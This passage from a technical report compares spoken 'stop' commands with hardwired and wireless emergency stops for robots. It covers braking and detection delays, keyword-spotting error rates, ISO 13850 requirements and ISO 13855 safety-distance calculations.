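How much braking matters depends on how long the robot takes to reach the stop signal. The table compares two routes. The slow route takes 4.3 s: 1.75 s for Whisper Base to wait for silence and transcribe the word, 2.2 s for a 4-billion-parameter model on the robot to produce its first token, and 0.37 s for the new instruction to wait for the next action chunk. The fast route uses a detector that recognises a 0.4 s "stop" almost as soon as the word ends, and a program that cancels the queue. Its time of 0.5 s is an illustrative value.

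| Robot | Braking time | Share of time-to-halt, slow route | Share of time-to-halt, fast route |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBR iiwa 7, category 0, slowest listed axis | 0.21 s | 5% | 30% |
| IRB 1200-7/0.7, category 1, base axis | 0.43 s | 9% | 46% |
| Warehouse robot at 1 m/s, braking at 2 m/s² | 0.5 s | 10% | 50% |
| Warehouse robot at 2 m/s, braking at 2 m/s² | 1.0 s | 19% | 67% |
| IRB 760 palletiser, category 1, base axis | 1.19 s | 22% | 70% |

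On the slow route, even the palletiser spends less than a quarter of its time-to-halt braking, so better brakes would barely help any of these robots until developers shorten the delay before the stop signal. On the fast route, braking takes up most of the time-to-halt for the heavy arm and the fast vehicle.

Braking accounts for a smaller share of the stopping distance than of the stopping time, because the robot slows as it brakes. On the fast route, braking accounts for more than half the distance only if it lasts longer than 1.0 s, as it just does for the palletiser. Halving the palletiser's delay before braking to 0.25 s would shorten its stopping distance by about 23%, compared with about 64% for halving its speed.

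## How a hardwired emergency stop compares

An emergency stop button bypasses speech recognition, the language model and the queue of planned movements. In the example below, the robot starts braking about 0.1 s after someone presses the button. With a spoken "stop", braking starts 0.5 s after the start of the word on the fast route and 4.3 s after it on the slow one. But the person first has to reach the button, which can take longer than saying a word.

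### From the button to the motors

While a machine is running, a small current flows through the closed contacts of its emergency stop button. Pressing the button breaks this circuit. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of the emergency stop standard ISO 13850, describes the principle of positive opening, in which the button separates the contacts through rigid parts, without relying on a spring. If the contacts have stuck together, the force of the hand can pull them apart. The same movement latches the button down.

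A safety controller or a simple switching device called a safety relay monitors the circuit. According to a Pilz relay manual on manuals.online, the relay's output contacts open at once if the input circuit has been open for more than 10 ms.

A safety controller, a computer that checks itself for faults, takes longer because it reads its inputs and runs its program in cycles. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that supervises a Unitree humanoid at work. Its input module adds 4 to 10 ms, and its program cycle takes 15 to 40 ms. If someone presses the button just after the controller has read its inputs, the press has to wait for the next cycle, so it is safer to allow for two cycles, or 80 ms.

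The relay or controller then removes the motors' torque, either by opening heavy switches in the power supply or by signalling the motor drive. SEW-Eurodrive's *Fixed response times* gives a maximum of 9 ms for one drive's safety electronics to switch off the torque output after a fault. A category 1 stop delays torque removal by design. SEW-Eurodrive's *SS1-t according to PL d (EN ISO 13849-1)* describes a version in which a timer triggers the removal, so the designer has to choose a delay long enough for the motor to stop.

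With 10 ms for the input, 80 ms for the controller and 10 ms for the drive, braking starts 0.1 s after the button is pressed. The braking itself usually takes longer, at 0.2 to 1.2 s for the arms in the previous section.

### Specified limits and observed delays

An emergency stop button is faster than a spoken "stop", and designers can also calculate its circuit's maximum delay in advance. SEW-Eurodrive tells designers to use the manufacturers' data to find the maximum response time of the whole chain, from the command device through the safety controller to the motor drive.

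Ding, Cui and colleagues label every delay in their system as specified, configured or measured. This distinction matters most for the radio link that carries the stop command to the robot. They measured delays of 30 to 39 ms on that link, but a later message could take longer. The watchdog timer, by contrast, has a configured limit of 192 ms.

The estimated maximum time from detecting a person to standstill is about 1.1 s, based on the longest measured radio delay. Using the configured limit on radio delay instead gives about 1.27 s, which is the safer figure to design for.

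No one has published a comparable limit for a spoken stop. Xiao and Cossovich report a median of 210 ms for their wheelchair arm, so about half the trials took longer, and they did not publish the slowest time. The arm succeeded in all 20 trials, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level.

Engineers calculate the reliability of an emergency stop circuit from data on its parts. Ding, Cui and colleagues cite 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 136 million hours, for a Siemens reference circuit with a button, a safety controller and two power switches. This rate is per hour of operation, so it can't be compared directly with a failure rate per spoken command. Nobody has produced a similar calculation for a speech recogniser.

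The two routes also fail differently. If a wire to the button comes loose, the current is cut and the machine stops. A dead microphone can produce the same signal as a quiet room, so a robot may keep working while unable to detect "stop". Software can regularly check that the microphone and recogniser are running, but this does not show that the recogniser would recognise a particular person's speech over the noise in the room.

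### What ISO 13850 requires

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the third edition of ISO 13850, covers all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The table compares the standard's main requirements with what a spoken stop can do.

| Requirement | Could a spoken stop meet it? | Main obstacle today |
|---|---|---|
| A manually actuated device starts the stop | No, under the present definition | A voice command has no such device |
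| A single human action is enough | Yes | Some systems need a wake word first |
| The function is available and working at all times | Not shown so far | Noise, software crashes and lost connections |
| It overrides all other functions in every operating mode | Yes, if it acts directly on the controller | Many systems treat "stop" as one more instruction |
| It stays in force until a person resets it by releasing the device | Only with a physical reset | Some systems accept a spoken release |
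| The reset does not start the machine | Yes | The old instruction may still be in place |

*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* describes its robot arm's stop function as an emergency stop. The arm stays stopped until the user says "okay". This reset matters because a worker who says "okay, what happened?" could release the stop by accident, as could a recognition error.

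ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to be reset by an intentional action on the device itself, such as twisting or pulling the button. In Control Design's *Standards guide the use of e-stops* (2023), two specialists from Schneider Electric advise placing the reset on the machine so that someone inspects it and finds out why the stop occurred.

None of these standards lists voice as a way to trigger an emergency stop. The 1996 edition lists mushroom-shaped buttons, wires, ropes, bars, handles and, in some cases, foot pedals. A summary of the 2015 edition by ANSI, the American standards institute, gives much the same list. The Schneider specialists rule out touchscreens because they have no electrical contact that the user's action forces open, and the same reason would rule out microphones.

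A robot can have an additional spoken stop as long as it also has a proper emergency stop. ISO describes even the emergency stop as a complementary measure that must not replace safeguards such as fences or light curtains (rows of light beams that detect a person crossing them). A light curtain works even if nobody notices the danger, whereas an emergency stop button and a voice command both depend on someone reacting in time.

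### Reaching for the button or speaking

A fair comparison has to start when the danger appears, because a person needs time to react whether they say "stop" or press a button. Fukaya (1993) measured this time for a button press in *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*. Participants kept one hand on a small robot arm and hit a key representing the emergency stop when they felt the arm move.

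Participants took 0.39 s on average when they already had a hand on the key and 0.72 s when they did not, so moving the hand added about 0.3 s. The shorter time is close to the 0.41 s that people needed to start speaking in the laboratory study described earlier, although those people responded to a visual signal.

Participants who were reading a book took 0.61 s with a hand on the key and 0.92 s with the hand away. They had also waited two to three minutes for the arm to move, so reading may not explain the whole increase. A distracted person would probably also be slower to say "stop".

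The time to reach a nearby button depends on its distance and size. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, estimate it with Fitts' law, a standard formula for aimed movements:

t_reach = I·log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance to the button, S is its size, and I is a constant of about 0.07 to 0.12 s. For a 4 cm button 50 cm away, the formula gives 0.26 to 0.44 s, in line with Fukaya's result.

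A button on a hand-held control unit is quicker to reach. Collins tested two button sizes in ten positions with 12 men in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (1989). Moving the hand to the button took 0.11 to 0.17 s on average, and the men reached the larger button on the front fastest.

When the emergency stop button is within reach, someone with a hand already on it can start the braking about 0.5 s after the danger appears, and someone who has to reach for it needs about 0.8 s. The fast spoken route takes about 0.9 s, including 0.4 s to say "stop". The button is therefore faster by about 0.4 s in the first case and 0.1 s in the second.

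**The button is 3 m away.** The person takes 1.9 s to walk 3 m at 1.6 m/s, the speed that safety engineers use for positioning protective devices. The table assumes that the time saved by stopping an arm's length short of the button cancels out the time needed to turn and start walking.

| Situation | Reacting | Reaching or walking | Press, or onset of word, to braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
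| Hand on the button | 0.4 s | 0 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Button within arm's reach | 0.4 s | 0.3 s | 0.1 s | 0.8 s |
| Button 3 m away | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 0.1 s | 2.4 s |
| Spoken stop, fast route | 0.4 s | 0 s | 0.5 s | 0.9 s |
| Spoken stop, slow route | 0.4 s | 0 s | 4.3 s | 4.7 s |

If the robot is moving at 1 m/s, it travels 2.4 m before braking when the person walks to the button, but 0.9 m with a fast spoken stop. On these figures, a fast spoken stop is quicker than the button almost as soon as the person has to take a step. A slow spoken stop is quicker only if the button is more than about 6.7 m away.

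These are typical human times, and some people take much longer. In an earlier experiment that Helander and colleagues cite, participants took 0.53 s on average to press a stop button after a robot moved unexpectedly, but two standard deviations above that average was 1.42 s. Even if the button's circuit has a guaranteed maximum delay, there is no guaranteed limit on how long a person takes to press it.

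A person can also shout while walking to the button. If the spoken stop works 95% of the time and the button always works, braking starts after 0.9 s in most cases and 2.4 s in the rest, for an average of about 1.0 s. This is much faster than using the button alone. If the robot misses the word, braking starts no later than it would with the button alone, as long as the person keeps walking until the robot has stopped.

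**A person may not have a hand free to press an emergency stop button.** A worker carrying a crate has to put it down or drop it before pressing the button, and some people cannot press a button at all. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a dancer who was resting near a robot arm with their prostheses removed, while a second person watched the arm with her hand over an emergency stop button. The arm changed direction and moved towards the dancer's legs. The second person pressed the button about two seconds later, and the arm stopped close to the dancer's thigh.

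That arrangement worked, but the dancer depended on someone else paying attention. The soft furniture placed behind the dancer for safety may also have made it harder to get away. A person who uses a wheelchair-mounted arm at home may have nobody to watch the robot, and a spoken stop may then be the only one they can trigger.

A spoken "stop" also helps people who can't find or reach the button. IDEC, which makes emergency-stop buttons, advises mounting them 0.6 to 1.7 m above the floor and near places where people work. This suits trained staff, but a visitor may not find the button in time, and a person the robot has pinned to the floor may not be able to reach it.

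### Wireless emergency stops

A person carrying a wireless stop button doesn't have to walk to reach it, but needs a free hand to press it. Unlike with a wired button, a lost radio connection could prevent the stop command from arriving. The usual solution is a heartbeat, a message that the button sends several times a second to confirm that the connection works and nobody has pressed the button. If the messages stop, the robot halts.

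Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, describe a wireless emergency stop, built from parts costing less than €90, for a tracked rescue robot. The hand-held sender transmits its state 20 times a second over two short-range radio links and about nine times a second over a slower backup link. When someone presses the button, it transmits the change immediately. The robot also cuts motor power if no message arrives on any of the links for 300 ms.

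The researchers switched the stop's state 1,000 times in each of five situations. They timed the release of the stop because residual voltage would have distorted the timing of a power cut. The radio message takes the same time whether it triggers or releases the stop.

| Situation | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m away, in line of sight | 8 ms | 29 ms |
| 12 m away, through a glass door | 8 ms | 62 ms |
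| 3 m away, behind a pillar | 8 ms | 113 ms |
| 12 m away, through a stone wall | 33 ms | 128 ms |
| 12 m away, backup link only | 249 ms | 268 ms |

At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, the robot would travel about 1 cm during a typical 8 ms delay. If all the links failed just as someone pressed the button, the robot could travel up to 45 cm before the 300 ms timeout cut the power. A shorter timeout would reduce this distance, but with a 100 ms timeout the backup link could no longer keep the robot running by itself, because its messages are about 110 ms apart.

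Standards allow wireless emergency stops under certain conditions. According to Control Design, IEC 60204-1 does not allow a wireless button to be the only way to trigger an emergency stop. A separate standard, IEC 62745 (IEC, 2017), covers wireless control and includes clauses on stopping, resetting and what happens when transmission ceases. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2025 standard for industrial robots now refers to IEC 62745 and requires measures against delayed messages. The robot standard excludes household robots and service robots that deal with the public.

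In August 2026, a humanoid robot at the World Robot Conference in Beijing fell onto its back and thrashed its limbs after its remote-control connection reportedly failed. NDTV (2026) reported that its operators struggled to power it down. It is not known whether the robot had a timeout for a lost connection.

A heartbeat signal can only trigger a stop, and the robot still needs a safe way to carry it out. Ding, Cui and colleagues interrupted the connection to their humanoid in four ways, three times each. The humanoid came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s every time.

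This stop depended on software that keeps the robot upright and runs on an ordinary computer without a safety rating. Cutting the power would be simpler and easier to certify, but the robot may then fall on someone. That is hard to reconcile with ISO 13850, which requires that an emergency stop create no additional hazards and that people can press the button without first considering the consequences.

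For such a robot, the external safety equipment can guarantee when it sends the stop command or detects a lost connection. The humanoid then takes another 0.3 to 1.0 s to come to a balanced standstill, and this delay is measured, not guaranteed, whether the command came from a button or a voice.

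## A stop-word detector that bypasses the language model

The fast route for a spoken "stop" is keyword spotting, in which a small model continuously monitors the microphone for one or a few fixed words. The model produces no transcript, so the command can reach the robot's controller without a full speech recogniser or a language model.

### From sound to a decision

The drone detector in *Normalise or condition?* recognises ten commands, including "stop", and shows how such a system works:

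1. The program cuts the sound into overlapping frames of 30 ms, starting a new one every 10 ms.
2. For each frame, it computes the energy in 40 frequency bands. The hiss of an "s" appears in the high bands and most of a vowel's energy in the low ones.
3. The latest 98 frames, about one second of sound, form a window.
4. Every 100 ms, a small neural network gives each command a score between 0 and 1. It also scores two other possibilities, a different word and noise without speech.
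5. The program averages each command's last three scores.
6. If a command's average exceeds a threshold of 0.7 twice in a row, the detector fires. It then ignores the same word for one second.

The smallest network has 57,000 parameters, compared with billions for the language models described earlier. Older detectors compared a statistical model of the keyword with one of all other sound, but small neural networks have generally been more accurate, according to the review *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2025).

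None of these steps requires the speaker to fall silent, so the detector needs no endpointing. Repeating the word gives the detector another chance to recognize it and doesn't prolong the wait.

### What sets the delay

For a detector of this kind, the first term of the time-to-halt sum is

t_hear = t_evidence + t_hop + t_smooth + t_compute

Here t_evidence is the time from the start of the word until the microphone has picked up enough of it for a high score. The detector then waits until it next computes a score (t_hop), which takes on average half the interval between scores. If smoothing requires further scores before the detector fires, t_smooth is the time they add.

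For the drone, t_hop averages 50 ms and computing takes about 3 ms. Requiring two scores in a row adds 100 ms, but averaging can add more. If the score jumped from 0 to 1 and stayed there, the three-score averages would be 0.33, 0.67, 1 and 1. The third would be the first above the 0.7 threshold, so the detector would fire on the fourth, 300 ms after the first high score. A threshold of 0.6 would make it fire 100 ms sooner, so lowering the threshold can shorten the delay as well as reduce misses.

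The one-second window covers sound that has already arrived, so it does not itself add a second of delay. But if the training recordings have the word in the middle of the window, the network may not give a high score until some sound after the word has arrived. A 0.4 s word in the middle of a one-second window has 0.3 s of sound after it.

*Sub-Model Short-Term Memory Convolutions for Keyword Spotting Systems on Device* (Warlewski, Czeczko and colleagues, 2026) tests how the interval between scores affects the delay. It uses Google's Speech Commands, a 2018 collection of one-second recordings of single words, including "stop". The last column converts the paper's results for a word lasting 0.4 s.

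| Time between scores | Average delay from the end of the word | Average delay from its onset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 550 to 601 ms | 0.95 to 1.00 s |
| 128 ms | −116 ms | 0.28 s |
| 64 ms | −146 ms | 0.25 s |
| 16 ms | −167 to −156 ms | 0.23 to 0.24 s |

A negative delay means the network identified the word before the speaker had finished it. Scoring every 128 ms instead of once a second saves about 0.7 s, but scoring every 16 ms saves at most another 0.05 s.

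Scoring once a second also misses words that are split between two windows. When the researchers added half a second of silence before and after each recording, one network's accuracy was 50% with one score per second and 97% with eight.

The researchers measured these delays up to the first correct score, without smoothing, and did not count false alarms in continuous sound. A robot should normally wait for more than one score before halting. With scores every 16 ms, requiring five in a row adds only 64 ms, but consecutive scores use mostly the same audio, so they are a weaker check than five scores from separate stretches of audio.

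A stop-word detector can respond faster than a general speech recogniser mainly because it does not wait for the speaker to fall silent, since both can compute quickly. Kolanur, Khyadad and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Traditional and Deep Learning Voice Recognition Models for Reliable Control*, built a small command recogniser for an industrial arm. On a laptop it took 85 ms per command, compared with 62 ms for Vosk and 110 ms for Kaldi, both general recognisers. They tested only "pick" and "place" and left "stop" for future work.

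A detector can respond late and still have a high detection rate. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, count a wake phrase as detected if the detector fires up to 0.5 s after the phrase ends. That is reasonable for a smart speaker, but a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel another half a metre in that time.

### How often detectors fail

A false reject is a missed word, and a false accept is a detection when nobody said the word. Raising the detection threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects, so a figure for one means little without the other.

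Kim and colleagues set this balance on one set of recordings by choosing the threshold that missed the fewest wake phrases while allowing at most 0.5 false accepts per hour. They then tested that threshold on new recordings. In *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions*, Saladukha, Koriabkin and colleagues (2025) compared detectors for smart speakers at a fixed rate of 0.1 false accepts per hour.

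"Stop" is harder to detect reliably than a typical wake phrase because it is shorter. Picovoice, which sells wake-word software, recommends words with at least six phonemes, or speech sounds, and "stop" has four.

microWakeWord's *Releases*, the release notes for an open-source detector, gives a rare figure for "stop" alone. The project's 2024 test model for the word produced about one false accept per hour on DipCo, a dataset of dinner-party conversations, while its longer wake phrases produced at most 0.2. The developer warns against leaving the "stop" model on all the time and intends it for moments such as when a timer is ringing. A robot could similarly ignore the detector while stationary.

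| Source | Word or phrase | Missed | False accepts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saladukha and colleagues, one microphone channel | Wake phrase | 7.5% | 0.1 |
| Saladukha and colleagues, with noise cancelling | Wake phrase | 5.5% | 0.1 |
| Kim and colleagues, full model | "Hey Snips" | 4.5% | 0.47 |
| Kim and colleagues, compressed model | "Hey Snips" | 6.7% | 0.26 |
| Picovoice, company figure | Wake phrase | Under 3% | Under 0.1 |
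| *Normalise or condition?*, noise as strong as the voice | Ten commands | 14.5% | 1 |
| *Normalise or condition?*, noise ten times as strong | Ten commands | 40.3% | 1 |
| microWakeWord | "Stop" | Not given | About 1 |
| Xiao and Cossovich | "Stop" | 0 of 20 | Not given |

None of these sources reports the delay, misses and false accepts together for "stop" alone. Xiao and Cossovich come closest, because they timed the stop and counted misses on a real arm. But members of their laboratory carried out the tests, and the paper gives no false-accept rate. Commercial figures are scarce too. According to *Voice Chapter 7* (2024), from the home-automation project Home Assistant, most companies treat false accepts per hour as a trade secret.

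High accuracy on short recordings cannot replace these figures. One of the drone networks, trained only on clean speech, correctly classified 98% of clean recordings but identified every sample of rotor noise alone as a command. Short tests on continuous sound can also mislead. Another version produced no false alarms in 4.4 hours of rotor noise, but its true rate could be as high as about 0.7 per hour. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector stays below 0.1 per hour takes about 30 hours of sound with no false alarms.

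### Choosing the threshold for "stop"

The low threshold that suits "stop" has a cost, because needless stops add up across a fleet.

At 0.1 false accepts per hour, 20 robots working 8 hours would make 0.1 × 20 × 8 = 16 needless stops a day. The table shows how much robot time is lost if a person has to walk over and restart each robot, which might take two minutes, or if software restarts it after five seconds. The developer of openWakeWord, the detector in Xiao and Cossovich's system, considers the table's middle rate the upper limit of what is reasonable (PyPI, *An open-source audio wake word (or phrase) detection framework*).

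| False accepts per robot per hour | Needless stops a day | Lost at 2 minutes each | Lost at 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 32 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| 0.5 | 80 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| 1 | 160 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 13.3 minutes |

Even the lowest false-alarm rate may lead staff to turn the detector off. If the fleet has one genuine spoken stop in a five-day week, 80 of its 81 stops are needless. Without the detector, "stop" has to go through the language model, and a robot moving at 1 m/s travels another 3.8 m before it brakes.

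Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if

r·ΔM·C_miss > ΔF·C_false

where r is the number of genuine stop commands per hour, ΔM is the reduction in the share missed, and ΔF is the increase in false accepts per hour. C_miss and C_false are the average costs of a miss and a needless stop.

If a robot receives one genuine stop command every 100 hours, and a lower threshold cuts misses from 7% to 4% but raises false accepts from 0.1 to 0.5 per hour, the robot makes about 1,330 more needless stops for each miss avoided. If each stop lasts five seconds, they take up less than two hours of robot time, which seems a small loss for avoiding a possible injury, but they take up 44 hours if each lasts two minutes. Developers can therefore use a more sensitive detector if the robot recovers quickly from needless stops.

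Developers have to set each detector's threshold from measured errors rather than copy it from another detector, because each network produces scores on its own scale. ESPHome's *Micro Wake Word*, the documentation for software that runs microWakeWord models, lists a threshold of 0.97 for "okay nabu", while the "stop" model's default is 0.5.

### Other voices, similar words and "don't stop"

Television is a common cause of false alarms. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) describes software that judges whether speech is meant for a device. Its false-trigger rate rose from 2.1% to 7.8% when a television was on. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) describes an app that alerts friends when it detects sounds of distress. Music and television caused many of one volunteer's false alarms. Because these alarms came close together, analyzing their timing cut 1,194 alarms to 11.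 A robot cannot wait for such an analysis before it halts, but it could use one to decide whether to resume.

The drone detector produced about one false alarm per hour in rotor noise alone, but 25 to 50 per hour when a loudspeaker also played sounds such as footsteps, alarms and traffic. Nearby speech, which included some of the command words, triggered it more than 100 times per hour. These counts cover all ten commands. Adding everyday sounds and other spoken words to the training data roughly halved the smaller network's false alarms.

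The researchers recommend a wake word to prevent most of the remaining alarms. That makes sense for commands such as "up" or "forward", but "stop" should work without one.

Words that sound like "stop", such as "step", "top" and "shop", can also trigger a detector. *Jarvis* (2026), which presents a voice assistant for meetings, trains its wake-word detector on synthetic phrases that sound like the wake phrase. It also treats a window containing less than half the wake phrase as a negative example, so that the detector does not fire on the opening sounds alone. For a 0.4 s "stop", this would discourage detection during the first 0.2 s.

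A detector trained only to find "stop" will also halt the robot when someone says "don't stop". A one-second window usually includes the previous word, so a network could learn to ignore "stop" after "don't". Halting in both cases is safer, because "Don't! Stop!" contains the same two words and ignoring it could be dangerous.

Even a perfect detector would react when one worker says "stop" to another, and one such remark can halt every robot within earshot.

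### Shouting, noise and other languages

*BERSting at the Screams* (2025) found that every full speech recogniser it tested was less accurate on shouted speech. The word error rates of the two worst-affected models rose by 33%. Fearful speech was also among the harder kinds of emotional speech for most models to transcribe. A small detector could have the same difficulty, so its training and test recordings should include people shouting the stop word over the robot's noise.

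With several microphones, software can separate a voice from noise that comes from other directions. Saladukha and colleagues tested this with noise about 30 times as powerful as the voice. With a single microphone, the detector missed 71% of wake phrases. Beamforming, which favours sound from one direction, reduced this to 13.5%, assuming that the software always chose the best direction. Adaptive noise cancelling reduced it to 2.8%.

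The noise canceller treats sound from more than a second earlier as noise and suppresses whatever comes from the same direction, so it may suppress a shouted "stop" from someone who was already talking. In recordings from everyday use, noise cancelling alone raised misses from 7.5% to 8.8%. Misses fell to 5.5% when the network also received the original sound and could use either version.

Software on the device can also adapt a detector to the noise of its own robot. For a detector on a drone, first trained on general background noise, this raised accuracy from 72.4% to 75.7%. Training the detector on another drone's rotor noise instead brought accuracy to about 81%, and further adaptation then made it slightly worse. Training on noise recorded from similar robots before deployment therefore seems more useful than adapting the detector later.

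Some of the drone detectors estimate background noise from the previous two seconds. These detectors lost 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy in strong noise when the motors changed speed just before a command. A wheeled robot could have the same problem if it speeds up towards someone just before they shout "stop".

**Several stop words.** In an emergency, people may use a word other than "stop" or speak another language. For example, an English detector may not respond to the Spanish "alto". *Hello Afrika* (2025) addresses the shortage of suitable recordings in Kinyarwanda.

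Each extra word adds false accepts. Four words at 0.1 false accepts per hour each would cause 64 needless stops a day in the fleet of 20. To stay at 16, the words would have to average 0.025 per hour each, which would require higher thresholds and cause more misses.

Kim and colleagues' method makes it easy to add a word, because it compares new sound with the average of 40 recordings and needs no further training. But in tests on single English words, two versions missed 12% and 19% of the target words and wrongly accepted about 1% of other words. Those miss rates are too high for a robot's only stop word, though the method could provide an additional one.

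### Halt first, interpret afterwards

A two-step design makes needless stops cheaper without delaying real ones. The detector halts the robot at once, and a language model then decides whether it should resume:

1. The detector fires, and the controller halts the robot and holds it at rest.
2. A program sends the last few seconds of speech to a language model, along with a description of what the robot was doing.
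3. The model recommends staying at rest, resuming or asking the person what they meant.
4. A separate program checks the recommendation and that the path is clear before it lets the robot move.

The model may still take several seconds to answer, but the robot has already stopped moving. *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for speech, in which the robot stops talking immediately when it detects "stop" or its own name, but classifies the intent of other interruptions before it responds.

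Software that estimates whom a person is addressing is much more useful after the halt than before it. *SAS* recognised 83% of speech meant for the device using sound alone, and 93% with a camera added. If the sound-only version filtered "stop" commands, it would discard about one in six. After the halt, it can help identify a "stop" that came from a television or was meant for a colleague.

The dangerous mistake in this design is resuming after a genuine command. Suppose the fleet has 16 needless stops and two genuine ones a day, and the model resumes after 90% of the needless ones. Staff then handle about four stops a day instead of 18. But if the model also resumes after 1% of the genuine ones, a robot will start moving against someone's order about once every 50 working days.

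The model should therefore recommend resuming only on clear evidence, such as a complete "don't stop". The robot can also give a warning and restart slowly. If anyone says "stop" again, only a person should be able to release that second stop. Because software can release the first stop, it cannot replace an ISO 13850 emergency stop.

### Where the stop signal goes

The detector's signal should go straight to the controller's stop input and cancel the queued actions. The halt token that Liu and colleagues use in VITA-E does both. If the signal goes only to the dialogue software, the robot may stop talking but keep moving.

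On the drone, "stop" becomes a speed command to the flight controller. This suits a machine that has to hover, but a wheeled robot may need the harder braking of a protective stop.

The detector should not share a busy processor with the language model. The drone detector runs on two ordinary processor cores, which leaves the graphics processor free for other models. One of Warlewski and colleagues' detectors uses about 6% of a 196 MHz microcontroller's capacity. Such a chip could keep monitoring for "stop" even if the robot's main computer crashed.

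Some robots prioritise "stop" but still send it through a full speech recogniser. The arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* has a high-priority channel for the word, but its software first submits the audio for transcription and repeatedly checks for the result. The paper does not report the stop's latency.

The puzzle-assembling arm in *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* accepts a command if Whisper's transcript differs from it by at most two edits. Its stop word is the Korean "meomchwo". If the stop word were the English "stop", the same rule would also accept "step", "shop" and "so".

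### ARMAR-7's grammar and language model

Birr, Bärmann and colleagues, in *Balancing Responsiveness, Reliability, and Flexibility in Natural-Language Robot Interaction*, describe a hybrid system for ARMAR-7, a humanoid robot at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The system first compares each transcribed command with a fixed grammar. One pattern accepts "bring", "give" or "fetch", followed by "me the", an object and sometimes a location. If a pattern matches, the robot runs the corresponding skill without calling a language model.

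If a command doesn't match the grammar, the system passes it to a language model. The system also records the commands the grammar has handled, so the model can interpret a follow-up such as "a little further" after "move one step forward".

A "stop" command in the grammar would avoid the language model's delay but still require full speech recognition. The robot also responds to commands only while in an active attention state, which someone can trigger by saying its name. It leaves this state after a timeout or when it starts speaking. Unless developers exempted "stop", the robot could fail to respond to a bystander who had not addressed it first, or to anyone who said "stop" while it was talking.

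When the language model has asked the user a question, the system skips the grammar and sends the reply straight to the model, so that an answer does not trigger a command by mistake. If the user says "stop" at that point, the word also goes through the model, which is slower.

Birr and colleagues describe the grammar as the low-latency part of the system but report no latency figures for either route. It is therefore unclear how much time the grammar saves or how long ARMAR-7 would take to halt after a spoken "stop".

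## Turning the delay into a safety distance

A light curtain or pressure-sensitive mat has to be far enough from a machine that a person who sets it off can't reach the machine before it stops. ISO 13855 is the international standard for setting this distance. It grew out of a 1998 European standard, and its third edition came out in November 2024, according to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), an interview with a standards specialist at the sensor maker.

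The standard converts a stopping time into a distance, so the same calculation can roughly estimate how far a person must be from the robot for a spoken "stop" to work. It is less clear whether anyone should rely on that estimate, because ISO wrote the standard for other kinds of devices.

### The ISO 13855 formula

The main formula is

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the separation distance, the minimum distance between a protective device and a hazard that lets the machine become safe before a person reaches the hazard. K × T is how far the person moves while the machine is stopping, and the other two terms are added to that distance. The table combines ISO's definitions with values from *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by Pilz, which makes safety equipment.

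| Symbol | Meaning | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| K | Speed of the approaching person | 1,600 mm/s for walking, 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand or arm |
| T | Overall system response time, from actuation of the sensing function until the intended risk reduction | The highest of ten measurements, or the response time of the safety controls plus the machine's stopping time plus a tolerance |
| D_DS | How far part of the body can get past the device before setting it off | Depends on the device, for example on the gaps between light beams |
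| Z | Supplement for the particular installation | Covers measurement errors, reflections or weakening brakes |

S must be at least 100 mm. If the higher speed gives a result above 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with 1,600 mm/s but must still allow at least 500 mm. For example, a response time of 0.28 s gives 560 mm at the higher speed and 448 mm at the lower one, so the designer would use 500 mm. The spoken stops in this section all take longer than 0.28 s, so the examples use 1,600 mm/s, or 1.6 m/s.

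T is shorter than time-to-halt. It starts when a person triggers the device, and the closest equivalent for a spoken stop is when a detector outputs the word. By then the person has usually spent about 0.4 s saying it, long enough to walk 0.64 m. T can also end earlier, because ISO allows it to end while parts of the machine are still moving if the risk is low enough. The examples below therefore use the whole time-to-halt instead of T.

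The formula so far suits a hazard that stays in one place. The 2024 edition adds a term, S_M, for a hazard that moves towards the person. For a machine with known, constant acceleration and deceleration, and a person who might approach from any direction, Pilz gives

S = (K × T) + D_DS + S_M + Z

S_M = v₀·T − (d/2)·t_m² + (a/2)·t_SRP/CS²

Here v₀ is the machine's speed at the start, d its deceleration and t_m the time it spends slowing down. The first term of S_M is the distance the machine would travel in that time if it never slowed, and the second subtracts the distance saved by braking. The third allows for a machine that is still accelerating, at a rate a, during the response time of the safety controls, t_SRP/CS. Pilz's version leaves out the extra braking distance from this added speed, so it slightly underestimates the distance for a machine that is speeding up.

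Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at a steady 1 m/s, starts to brake 0.5 s after the onset of "stop" and slows at 2 m/s² until it stops 0.5 s later. S_M is 1 × 1 − 1 × 0.25 = 0.75 m, which matches the basic distance formula. A person walking towards the robot covers 1.6 m in that second, so the person and the robot need to be 2.35 m apart when the person begins to speak, before any allowance for D_DS and Z.

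### The formula for robots that share a space with people

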